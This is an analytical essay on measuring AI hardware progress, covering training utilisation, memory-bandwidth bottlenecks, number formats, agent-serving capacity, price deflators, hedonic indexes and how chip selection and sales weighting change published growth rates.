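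Few leading companies publish utilisation. These are some of the figures for large runs, newest first, with percentages calculated from the 16-bit peak:

| Model | Chips | Achieved TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000 GPUs | 390 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 385 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 380 to 430 | 38% to 43% |
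| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 127 | 46% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100s | 27 | 21% |

The first two rows overstate utilisation, because Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek did much of this training in FP8, for which the peak is twice as high. (The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The figure for Behemoth assumes H100s.) Both runs reached about 20% of the FP8 peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses the 16-bit peak and gives two values, 39% and 44%. The higher one includes calculations linking each token to later tokens, which the model ignores. The utilisation of DeepSeek's run can therefore be given as 19%, 39% or 44%, depending on which peak is used and which calculations are counted.

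The two FP8 runs, Behemoth and DeepSeek-V3, were no faster per chip than Llama 3.1, which used 16 bits. This isn't a clean test of FP8, because both FP8 runs trained "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, and this routing adds traffic between chips. Still, anyone who assumed that FP8 would double training speed would have been wrong about both runs.

Utilisation also matters for estimating a model's training compute from the hardware used. This is one of two methods that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes for the EU's AI Act.

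### Waiting for data

Slow clocks and communication between chips cause some of the lost speed. Memory access also slows programs, because a chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and most of a large model's numbers are stored in memory outside the processor.

Akash Network, a cloud computing company, explains how to tell whether arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed. A program's "arithmetic intensity" is the number of operations it performs per byte it reads. The comparable ratio for a chip is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read data). If the program's ratio is lower than the chip's, memory is the bottleneck, and the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and its peak FP16 speed is 989 teraFLOP per second, so its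 ratio is about 295 FLOP per byte.

*Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, uses the example of a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In a 16-bit format the parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them to produce each token, which takes 4.2 milliseconds on an H100. The arithmetic for each token is about 14 billion FLOP, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, and would take 0.014 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.3% of the time. A chip with ten times the peak speed and the same memory would be no faster at this task.

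The standard remedy is to serve many users at once, because the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. With 300 users the intensity rises to about 300, which would be just enough to keep an H100 busy. But the chip also stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every earlier token in each conversation, and users can share these only if their texts begin the same way. For this model the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, so an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for the model and about 30 such conversations. Each step then spends about 23 milliseconds reading memory and half a millisecond on arithmetic, so the chip runs at about 2% of its peak even with its memory full. Newer models have much smaller caches per token, but their conversations are also much longer.

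Programs limited by memory bandwidth have fallen further short of chips' peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Arithmetic speed therefore grew by 62% a year and bandwidth by about 23%, so the arithmetic available per byte of bandwidth grew by roughly 30% a year (1.62 / 1.23 = 1.32). A program whose speed depends entirely on bandwidth would have sped up by about 23% a year.

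Other estimates of this gap vary with the treatment of tensor cores. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, whose main trend excludes tensor cores, arithmetic speed grows 36% a year and bandwidth 19%, so the gap widens by only 14% a year. Akash Network cites an estimate by Gholami and colleagues that arithmetic speed triples every two years while memory speed rises 1.6-fold, which widens the gap by 37% a year.

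Shorter number formats make the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives Nvidia's B200 a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and a dense FP4 speed of 9,000 TFLOP/s, or 1,125 FLOP per byte. In FP16 the ratio is about 280, slightly below the H100's. But an FP4 number occupies half a byte and an FP16 number two bytes, so the chip can do about 560 operations per number read in either format. Moving a model from FP16 to FP4 therefore cuts reading time and arithmetic time by the same factor.

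A chart of peak FLOP/s would also show no progress between Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have the same peak arithmetic speed. But the H200 has more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes per second, and could run the Llama 2 example 43% faster.

### Whether peak and achieved speed grow together

Peak speed and achieved speed grow at the same rate only if utilisation has no trend. Achieved speed is then a constant multiple of the peak, so using peak figures to measure progress gives the wrong level but the right growth rate. If utilisation rose steadily from 30% to 40% over eight years, for example, peak growth of 36% a year would mean achieved growth of 41%.

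Supercomputers provide the longest record for comparing peak speed with the speed that programs reach. The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year, gives each machine's theoretical peak (Rpeak) and its measured speed at solving a huge set of linear equations (Rmax). That task is mostly FP64 matrix multiplication, which suits the hardware. Many operators also run HPCG, a benchmark closer to ordinary simulations, in which most of the numbers are zero and the machine spends much of its time fetching data. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s).

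| Machine | Rpeak | Rmax | HPCG | Rmax / Rpeak | HPCG / Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (2011) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.60 | 93% | 5.3% |
| Summit (2018) | 201 | 149 | 2.9 | 74% | 1.5% |
| Fugaku (2020) | 537 | 442 | 16.0 | 82% | 3.0% |
| El Capitan (2024) | 2,746 | 1,742 | 17.4 | 63% | 0.6% |

From the K computer to El Capitan, Rpeak grew 53% a year, Rmax 48% and HPCG speed 30%. The two Japanese machines, K and Fugaku, use ordinary processors without GPUs and have unusually fast memory for their arithmetic speed, so including them exaggerates how far HPCG speed has fallen behind peak speed. From Summit to El Capitan, which both rely on GPUs, the rates are 55%, 51% and 35%. These rates compare whole machines of different sizes, so they don't describe single chips. El Capitan has five times Fugaku's peak speed but is only 9% faster on HPCG, so peak speed is a bad guide to progress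 for simulations that resemble HPCG.

In AI training, by contrast, the share of peak speed that programs reach has risen. GPT-3's training reached 21% of the V100's peak, and Llama 3.1's reached about 41% of the H100's. In the five years between the releases of those two chips, peak 16-bit tensor-core speed grew 51% a year, while the speed achieved in these runs grew 72% a year. Two runs are weak evidence for a growth rate, and GPT-3's share was probably low even for its time. Most of the improvement had happened by 2022, when PaLM reached 46%. Since then, published values for large runs have stayed near 40% of the 16-bit peak, so the constant-multiple defence has worked fairly well for large-scale 16-bit training in the past few years.

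Peak speed is a less reliable guide to training speed when the peak comes from a new number format. MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the June 2025 round, Nvidia trained the Llama 3.1 405B test model in about 27 minutes with 2,496 Blackwell GPUs, using FP8. In the November 2025 round, it used FP4 and 2,560 Blackwell GPUs, and took 18.8 minutes. Going from FP8 to FP4 doubles the peak, but training became only 45% faster, and better software may explain part of that. Some of the calculation has to stay in longer formats to keep the model accurate, and the chips take just as long to do everything that isn't matrix multiplication.

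The speedup from one generation of chips to the next depends heavily on the workload. The first three rows below come from Nvidia's accounts of its MLPerf results. "Hopper" is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and the GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 sold with an Nvidia CPU.

| Chips compared | Task | Ratio of dense peaks | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB200 | Training Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 (FP8) | 2.2 |
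| Hopper to B200 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 2.3 (FP8) | 2.5 |
| Hopper to GB300 | Training Llama 3.1 405B | about 7 (FP8 to FP4) | over 4 |
| GB200 to GB300 | Answering with very long inputs | 1.5 (FP4) | up to 1.5 |
| H200 to GB300 | Serving AI agents | about 7 (FP8 to FP4) | 41 |

When both chips use the same format for training, the measured gain is close to the ratio of their peak speeds. The reported gain from the GB200 to the GB300 is also close to that ratio. NVIDIA reports up to 1.5 times lower cost per token when a model processes inputs of 128,000 tokens, such as a large body of computer code. A chip can process many input tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads a parameter, and the GB300's faster arithmetic helps. Because the reported gain is in cost, it also depends on what the two chips cost to run.

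The gain for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task in many steps, is much further from the gain in peak speed. NVIDIA cites results from the AgentPerf benchmark in which a GB300 served 57.5 agents at once and an H200 served 1.4. Per megawatt, the gain was about 24-fold. NVIDIA chose which results to publicise. The benchmark also requires a minimum quality of service, so a chip gets no credit for a load at which it just misses the target.

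A modest increase in memory capacity could still produce a large gain. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the memory that holds the KV cache, whereas simple tests with inputs of fixed length mostly reflect the chip's basic speed. Suppose a model takes up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 19,300 gigabytes. Fast links connect all its chips, so the rack needs only one copy of the model and has about 257 gigabytes per chip left. Per chip, the GB300 has 1.9 times as much memory as the H200 but 6.3 times as much room for conversations. Its higher bandwidth and arithmetic speed add to that advantage.

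### New computing power and capacity to run agents

Epoch AI published two growth rates in late 2026 that show how this difference affects a worldwide statistic. In October, it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents.

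The October series adds up each chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it understands that the major companies now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and running models. The November estimate instead uses an "Inference Performance Index" (inference means running a trained model). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does.

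The two estimates also count different chips. The 2.5-fold rate is for new sales, and the 4.6-fold rise is for all chips sold so far. To separate the two effects, we can use a third figure from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year in which agent capacity grew 4.6-fold. Counting all chips instead of new sales therefore multiplies the growth by 2.6 / 2.5 = 1.04, and changing the performance measure multiplies it by 4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add, about 6% of the difference comes from which chips are counted and 94% from the performance measure. Because the published figures are rounded, the first share could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. The periods also differ, since the 2.5-fold rate is an average since 2024 and the other two figures cover a single year.

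Counting all chips makes so little difference because, when sales grow fast, recent chips soon make up most of the total, so the total grows almost as fast as sales do. If sales were 1 unit in 2022, rose sixfold in 2023 and then grew 2.5-fold each year, the total sold would grow sevenfold in 2023, about 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. The choice matters more just after a sudden change in sales growth.

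The factor of 1.77 is an average over old and new chips, so the newest chips must have improved by more. If total computing power grew from 1 to 2.6 and agent capacity from 1 to 4.6, then 1.6 units of new computing power added 3.6 units of agent capacity. Each new unit therefore supported 2.25 times as many agents as an old one, assuming that nobody retired older chips. This gain is modest compared with the AgentPerf result, which implies that a GB300 serves about 18 times as many agents as an H200 for the same peak 8-bit speed. The two results needn't agree, because the worldwide total includes chips from other makers and many Blackwell chips were already in use at the start of the year. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that Epoch AI's index exaggerates the advantage of new hardware.

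The 8-bit series is the more natural choice for measuring the supply of computing power for training, where achieved speed has stayed closer to the peak, but it can give badly wrong estimates for agents. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that a shortage was probably near if trends continued, particularly for the long-context work that agents do. Someone who checked that warning against growth in 8-bit computing power would have underestimated the supply of agent capacity by 43% after one year.

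## Which price and which dollar

Performance per dollar depends on how an analyst measures both the performance and the dollars. The price can be the seller's list price, the price buyers paid, the cost of renting the chip, or what a company such as Google pays to have its own chip made. The analyst can leave the dollars unadjusted ("nominal") or use a price index, called a deflator, to make dollars of different years comparable. The deflator can track prices in general or chip prices, with an allowance for improving quality in the chip index.

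### What a chip costs

Nvidia usually doesn't announce an official retail price for its best datacentre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore collected release prices from GPU databases and other websites, and estimated the B300's price from that of the multi-GPU system that contains it. About a third of their GPUs had no available price, so they left those out of the per-dollar trends.

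The yearly price rise of about 15% (14.8% before rounding) was calculated from the remaining GPUs. For the fastest GPU of each year, the price rose by 22.7% a year. The fastest GPUs also gained speed more quickly, at 69% a year in FP16, but not by enough to offset their faster price growth. Their performance per dollar grew by about 38% a year, compared with 41% for the whole range.

A release price also does not reflect later price changes. Epoch AI instead estimates what buyers paid, using reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. By its estimates, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices cover the accelerator card or module but not the server around it.

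Leaving the rest of the machine out of the price can change the measured growth rate. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, describes a Dell computer that cost $809 in 2005, including $218 for its Intel processor. Disk drives, software and assembly made up most of the rest. He calculates that if computation fell from 100% of a computer's cost in 1965 to 25% in 2005, counting only the computational part would raise the yearly price decline from 45% to 48%. Under that assumption, the omission quadruples the apparent value for money in 2005 but adds little to a growth rate measured over forty years.

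Most Google and Amazon chips have no sale price, because the companies use the chips themselves or rent them out through their cloud services. Epoch AI instead uses its estimate of what each company pays its manufacturing partners, which covers the components and the partner's profit margin. Nvidia's prices also include Nvidia's own margin, which is typically much higher. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times as much.

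Google and Amazon get their computing at about that cost, so the figures are a fair guide to what the two companies can afford, but they are too favourable as a guide to what anyone else would pay. If Google sold the TPU v6e at twice its cost, the chip's advantage over the GB300 would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.3-fold.

Rental cost depends on how long a chip lasts and how much its owner uses it. Nordhaus uses rental cost in his long-run series. He takes 10% of a machine's price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, divides the total by 2,000 hours of use, and adds running costs. For a $30,000 H100, interest and depreciation come to $6,000 a year, or $3 an hour. With 8,000 hours of use a year, they would come to $0.75 an hour.

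If these assumptions stay the same, rental cost is a fixed share of the purchase price and the growth rate doesn't change. But suppose owners come to expect a chip to lose 30% of its value each year instead of 10%. The yearly charge then doubles from 20% to 40% of the purchase price, and computing becomes more expensive to rent even though the chips cost the same to buy.

### Epoch AI's 2026 study

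Epoch AI's study of performance per dollar covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, sold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter it calculates:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Total Processing Performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by its bit width. Epoch AI weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, converts the spending into late-2025 dollars with the US consumer price index (CPI), and fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarters.

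This produces the 49% annual growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, which doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. The 90% interval, from resampling the data, is 36% to 66% a year. In nominal dollars the growth rate is 45%. Adding up the study's quarterly figures gives these yearly totals, in which an H100 at its 2025 price has a performance per dollar of 1:

| Year | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Change from previous year |
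|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 0.88 | |
| 2024 | 120 | 1.09 | 23% |
| 2025 | 196 | 2.08 | 91% |

Until mid-2024, while most spending still went to the H100 and H200, growth was only 6% a year. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. The GB200 offers 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The GB300 adds another third, probably because of its unusually fast FP4 units.

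There was only one jump in three years, so 49% is a poor guide to any particular year. The figure also depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, because the fitted line is steeper than a straight line between those two quarters. Epoch AI's interval includes both figures and summarizes the evidence better than either.

Pricing Google's and Amazon's own chips at cost raises the level of performance per dollar and, slightly, its growth rate. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e were not on sale in 2023, but by the end of 2025 they made up about 5% of spending and supplied 11% of the computing power. Doubling the price of both chips and refitting the trend lowers growth from 49% to about 44% a year. This probably overstates the effect, because the test leaves Google's older chips at cost, since the published table groups them with other makers' chips. Doubling the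 prices of Google's older chips too would lower performance per dollar in the early quarters and bring the growth rate back up.

### Adjusting for general inflation

The difference between 45% and 49% a year comes entirely from consumer price inflation of about 2.8% a year (1.49 / 1.45 = 1.028). For example, Epoch AI assigns Trainium2 a single nominal price, and the chip's speed never changed, yet its inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rises from 4.19 to 4.38 between early 2024 and late 2025. Other prices rose over those seven quarters, so the same number of dollars bought fewer other goods by the end.

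Nominal dollars are fine for someone with a fixed dollar budget, but constant dollars are better for comparing the cost of computing with the cost of everything else. Del Sozzo and colleagues report nominal prices and let readers choose a deflator. Their 41% is therefore in nominal dollars, while Epoch AI's 49% is in constant dollars. Epoch AI's nominal figure is 45%. The two studies also differ in their chips, weights and years.

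The CPI measures the prices of what households buy. The price index for gross domestic product (GDP) covers the economy's whole output, and Nordhaus uses it for his main cost series. He notes that deflating computer prices this way is flawed because the index includes computers, so their falling price lowers the deflator too. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a series that avoids most of this problem, *Gross domestic product excluding final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*.

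Nordhaus also divides the cost of computing by the hourly wage, which gives the hours of work needed to pay for a computation. Wages rose faster than prices, so the cost of computing fell faster by this measure than it did after adjusting for inflation.

### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

Statistical agencies need chip price indexes that adjust for quality, because the chips on sale change from year to year. The traditional solution is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each product while it is on sale and averages the changes.

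A matched-model index works badly if sellers change prices only when they introduce a new model. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, describe an Intel processor, the i5-6400, that went on sale for $182 in 2015. In 2017 Intel replaced it with the i5-7400, which also sold for $182 but had a base speed about 11% higher (3.0 GHz instead of 2.7). A strict matched-model index would show no change, because neither model's price moved.

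A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate how price depends on quality, and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, did this for Intel's desktop processors. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted the equation

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

where P is a chip's price, S is its score on a standard set of computing tasks, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d measures how much the price changed at a given speed. For 2009 and 2010, d was −0.438. Since e^−0.438 is 0.645, a chip of given performance became about 35% cheaper.

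Their preferred index uses only the prices from each chip's first year on sale. The table compares the yearly price decline in this index with the declines in two other hedonic indexes and the official US producer price index for microprocessors.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, test scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all posted prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
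| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

All four fell quickly at first, because Intel cut the prices of older chips whenever better ones appeared. Every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012 did. The official index was a matched-model index at the time, so its decline nearly stopped while new chips kept getting better.

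Byrne and colleagues couldn't establish why the price cuts stopped. Intel may have kept the prices of older chips unchanged, in which case few people would have kept buying them. Or it may have given large customers growing discounts that its price lists didn't show. The economist Kenneth Flamm doubted the second explanation because he found no break in the relationship between Intel's list prices and a sample of retail prices. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices reveal little about deals with large computer makers. Using first-year prices is sensible under either explanation, as long as any discounts on new chips stayed about the same.

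A larger dispute was over how to measure quality, which determines how accurate a hedonic index can be. The third row of the table uses technical features such as clock speed and number of cores, as Flamm had done, and shows a much slower price decline after 2004. Clock speeds stopped rising around then because the chips ran too hot, and Intel improved performance in other ways. Test scores rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which supports Byrne and colleagues' view that the features missed much of the improvement.

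The hedonic index and a simple performance-per-dollar figure weight speed differently, so a 42% decline in the index also doesn't mean that the price per unit of performance fell by 42%. In the later years b was about 2.6, so a chip that scored twice as high sold for about six times as much. The index adjusts for gains in speed at that rate, while a performance-per-dollar figure counts a chip that is twice as fast as worth twice as much.

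Adams and Sawyer report that the US producer price index for microprocessors has since switched to a hedonic regression. In *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024), the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that, starting with the data for January 2024, it would also correct an error that arises when the calculation converts average logarithms back into prices. The finding about the 2009–2013 index therefore doesn't apply directly to today's index. But Atalay, Hortaçsu and Kimmel find signs that standard price indexes miss quality improvements in fast-changing industries, and estimate that this understates productivity growth in durable-goods manufacturing by 1.4 percentage points a year.

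AI chips raise the same problem as Intel's processors. In Epoch AI's data, the price changes for only one product line, the H100 and H200, which became about 7% cheaper each year in nominal dollars. A matched-model index built from these prices would fall by less than 7% a year, while performance per dollar in the same data grew 45%. Prices look steadier than they were because Epoch AI uses one price per chip and doesn't capture later discounts, but most of the real gain came from new models.

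Prices for using AI models follow a similar pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, roughly seven times the rate measured by matched-model methods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which covers February 2024 to October 2026, finds a hedonic decline of 70% a year. Its matched-model index falls 14% a year if all models are weighted equally and rises 11% if heavily used models get more weight.

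### Counting the same progress twice

Using a quality-adjusted chip index to deflate prices in a performance-per-dollar figure removes the progress that the figure should measure, although such an index may look like the natural deflator for chip prices. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, speed grows 62% a year and the price of a chip grows 14.8%, so the price of a fixed amount of speed is multiplied by 1.148 / 1.62 = 0.709 each year, a fall of 29%. A perfect quality-adjusted index for this purpose would fall at the same rate.

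| Deflator | Calculation | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 / 1.148 | 41% |
| General inflation of 3% | 1.62 / (1.148 / 1.03) | 45% |
| Perfect quality-adjusted chip index | 1.62 / (1.148 / 0.709) | 0% |

In the last row, dividing the chip's price by the index makes its "real" price grow 62% a year. That price now measures how much computing the chip contains rather than what the buyer gives up, so dividing speed by it is dividing speed by speed. If the index missed, say, half of the improvement, the ratio would grow somewhat, but that growth would measure only the index's errors.

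The opposite mistake is to count a performance gain separately from a quality-adjusted price fall that already reflects it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite Byrne and colleagues for a 42% yearly fall in Intel's processor prices and a 29% yearly rise in performance, and say that both increased performance per dollar. But the 42% figure is adjusted for quality, so it already includes the performance gain. Without that adjustment, the average list price of Intel's new chips fell only 11% a year.

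Performance per dollar therefore grew about 45% a year (1.29 / 0.89), not the 122% you get by combining the two cited figures (1.29 / 0.58). Over the nine years from 2004 to 2013, the first rate gives a 28-fold improvement and the second a 1,300-fold one. Pilz and colleagues don't combine the two figures, and their argument doesn't depend on it, but a reader could easily combine them.

A quality-adjusted price index is the right tool for converting total spending into a quantity of computing. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose 63% in constant dollars, from $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025. Each dollar bought 91% more computing, so the price of a fixed amount of computing fell by 48%, and buyers got about 3.1 times as much computing as the year before (1.63 / 0.52). Adjusting spending only for consumer prices would put the increase in computing at 63%.

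Estimates for the US economy show a similar gap. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports research in which US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Computing capacity grew more than threefold a year, so the price per unit of capacity must have fallen by at least 19% a year.

National accounts make this conversion difficult. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen complain that the accounts have no separate line for AI investment. The closest official deflator, which covers computers and peripheral equipment of all kinds, rose 5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. Applying it to AI chips would suggest that the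 quantity of computing had grown more slowly than spending.

A good deflator matters because falling prices can hide growth in output. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) explains that AI revenue grows only moderately when the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as output rises. For the same reason, semiconductors remained a modest share of GDP for decades.

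### Three years and thirty

Nordhaus's series covers 253 computing devices and methods, from arithmetic by hand in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. The cost of computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion when adjusted for GDP prices, and by 73 trillion when measured in hours of work. The yearly rates are close, at 19.1% and 20.6%, but over 156 years the choice of deflator makes a tenfold difference.

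Those rates are logarithmic, like the slope b in the standard trend line, and need converting before they can be compared with rates for AI chips. Nordhaus finds that the cost of computation fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. In ordinary percentages, performance per dollar grew 45% a year and then 90%. Epoch AI's 49% for recent AI chips is close to the earlier rate and well below the later one. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus measures speed on standard tasks and Epoch AI uses theoretical peaks. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the long-run record to newer kinds of chip and to cloud computing, and finds that costs kept falling quickly, but more slowly from the mid-2010s.

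Over three years, the choice of price matters more than the choice between nominal and constant dollars. General inflation of 3% a year adds up to only 9%, while a maker's cost and a market price can easily differ by a factor of two. If a chip series starts with makers' costs and ends with market prices twice as high, true growth in performance per dollar of 41% a year appears as 12%. A similar distortion could soon affect part of Epoch AI's data, because Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, although the data do not yet include those sales.

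Over thirty years, the same switch would lower the growth rate only from 41% to 38%, because its effect spreads over more years. The effect of inflation doesn't shrink over a longer period. The US GDP price index without computers rose 3.3-fold between early 1978 and 2017, or about 3% a year, and at that rate prices rise 2.4-fold in thirty years. A three-year series therefore needs the same kind of price throughout, and a thirty-year series also needs a general deflator.

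## Which chips are in the dataset and how they are weighted

Two analysts who use the same number format and the same kind of price can still publish different growth rates if they start from different lists of chips. A list may cover only datacentre chips or include consumer graphics cards, and it may follow one maker or all of them. The analyst also decides which years to cover, whether to include every model or only the fastest of each year, how to weight each chip, and how to handle chips whose price or speed is unknown.

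### Six invented chips

Suppose a company releases a basic chip and a top chip every two years, and sells 100,000 chips in each of those years.

| Year | Chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Basic | 50 | 90,000 |
| 2020 | Top | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2022 | Basic | 70 | 50,000 |
| 2022 | Top | 200 | 50,000 |
| 2024 | Basic | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | Top | 400 | 90,000 |

A line fitted to all six chips rises 30% a year. A line fitted to the fastest chip of each year rises 41%, because the top speed quadruples in four years while the basic speed doubles. Weighting each chip by its sales gives a line that rises 60% a year. Over ten years, these rates multiply speed by 13, 32 and 108 respectively.

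Because the years are evenly spaced and carry equal weight, the slope b is the change in the average of ln P between 2020 and 2024, divided by four. With all six chips weighted equally, the average rises by (ln 4 + ln 2) / 2 = 1.04, so b = 0.26. With sales weights, it rises from 0.9 ln 50 + 0.1 ln 100 = 3.98 to 0.1 ln 100 + 0.9 ln 400 = 5.85, so b = 0.47.

The sales-weighted rate is higher than the growth rate of either product line because buyers moved from the basic chip to the top one. If they had kept buying nine basic chips for every top chip, the rate would be only 21%. Sales weights are right for estimating how much computing power the world has bought, but they mix progress in chips with changes in what people buy. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, for example, rose sharply when buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

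Missing data can matter as much as weighting. If the analyst drops the 2024 basic chip because its price is unknown, the growth rate for the remaining five chips rises from 30% to 50%. Dropping the 2020 basic chip instead lowers it to 20%. Chips near either end of the period have the most influence on the slope.

### Epoch AI's broad lists

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing lists, of 223 and 413 graphics cards, and removed duplicates. This left 470 cards from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Their FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is 33% growth a year.

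The study argued for a large dataset because earlier estimates of the time for a tenfold improvement in speed per dollar ranged from about 5 to 15 years. Bergal (2019) gave one of the faster estimates, a doubling every 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 operation, but Epoch AI noted that it relied on only nine data points.

Different subsets of the 470 cards gave different rates:

| Cards | Number | Doubling time of speed per dollar | Growth per year |
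|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Used for notable machine-learning models | 26 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 26% |

Epoch AI didn't take the 40% as evidence of faster hardware progress. Research labs may have started buying better cards, as the buyers in the invented example did. With only 26 cards, the 95% range was also wide, from about 25% to 57% a year. The best-value cards improved more slowly than the whole list, so the rest of the market was catching up with them. In the invented example, the best chips pulled away from the rest, so including only the best chips can raise or lower the growth rate.

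The start date also affected the result. Epoch AI dropped cards from before 2006 because most had no published theoretical speed and they predated the features that let GPUs run general-purpose programs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) puts Epoch AI's trend for 2006 to 2021 at about 26% a year, which matches the rate for the best-value cards. It argues that about 20% is more realistic because progress before 2008 was unusually fast, so leaving out the first two of the fifteen years lowers the growth rate by about a quarter.

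Leaving out cards without known prices could have biased the result, so Epoch AI also fitted a speed trend to 1,848 cards with and without known prices. The trend was almost the same. Cards with known prices tended to be faster, but this mainly raised the estimated speed rather than changing its growth rate.

Epoch AI removed the FP16 speeds of 20 cards as probable errors because they were listed at about a sixtieth of the cards' FP32 speeds. Some of these figures may have been correct, since Nvidia's consumer cards of 2016 ran FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 speed. Removing them was still sensible, because nobody would choose to run FP16 work that slowly.

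The use of FP32 was a bigger problem. One of the study's authors later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats. The author still considered the post accurate in a narrow technical sense, but now thought effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

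Epoch AI's 2023 study treated each number format separately. It compared 47 accelerators commonly used in machine-learning experiments with 1,948 general GPUs. It fitted an FP32 trend to 45 of the accelerators but gave no growth rates for tensor-core speeds, because only seven or eight chips had data in each of the main tensor-core formats.

Comparing chips separately in each number format is useful because the best chip in one format can be a poor choice in another. In the 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, had the best speed per dollar in FP32. In the 4-bit integer format INT4, Nvidia's RTX 4090 had about ten times the AMD card's speed per dollar. A buyer who ranked chips by FP32 alone would have chosen the wrong card for most AI work.

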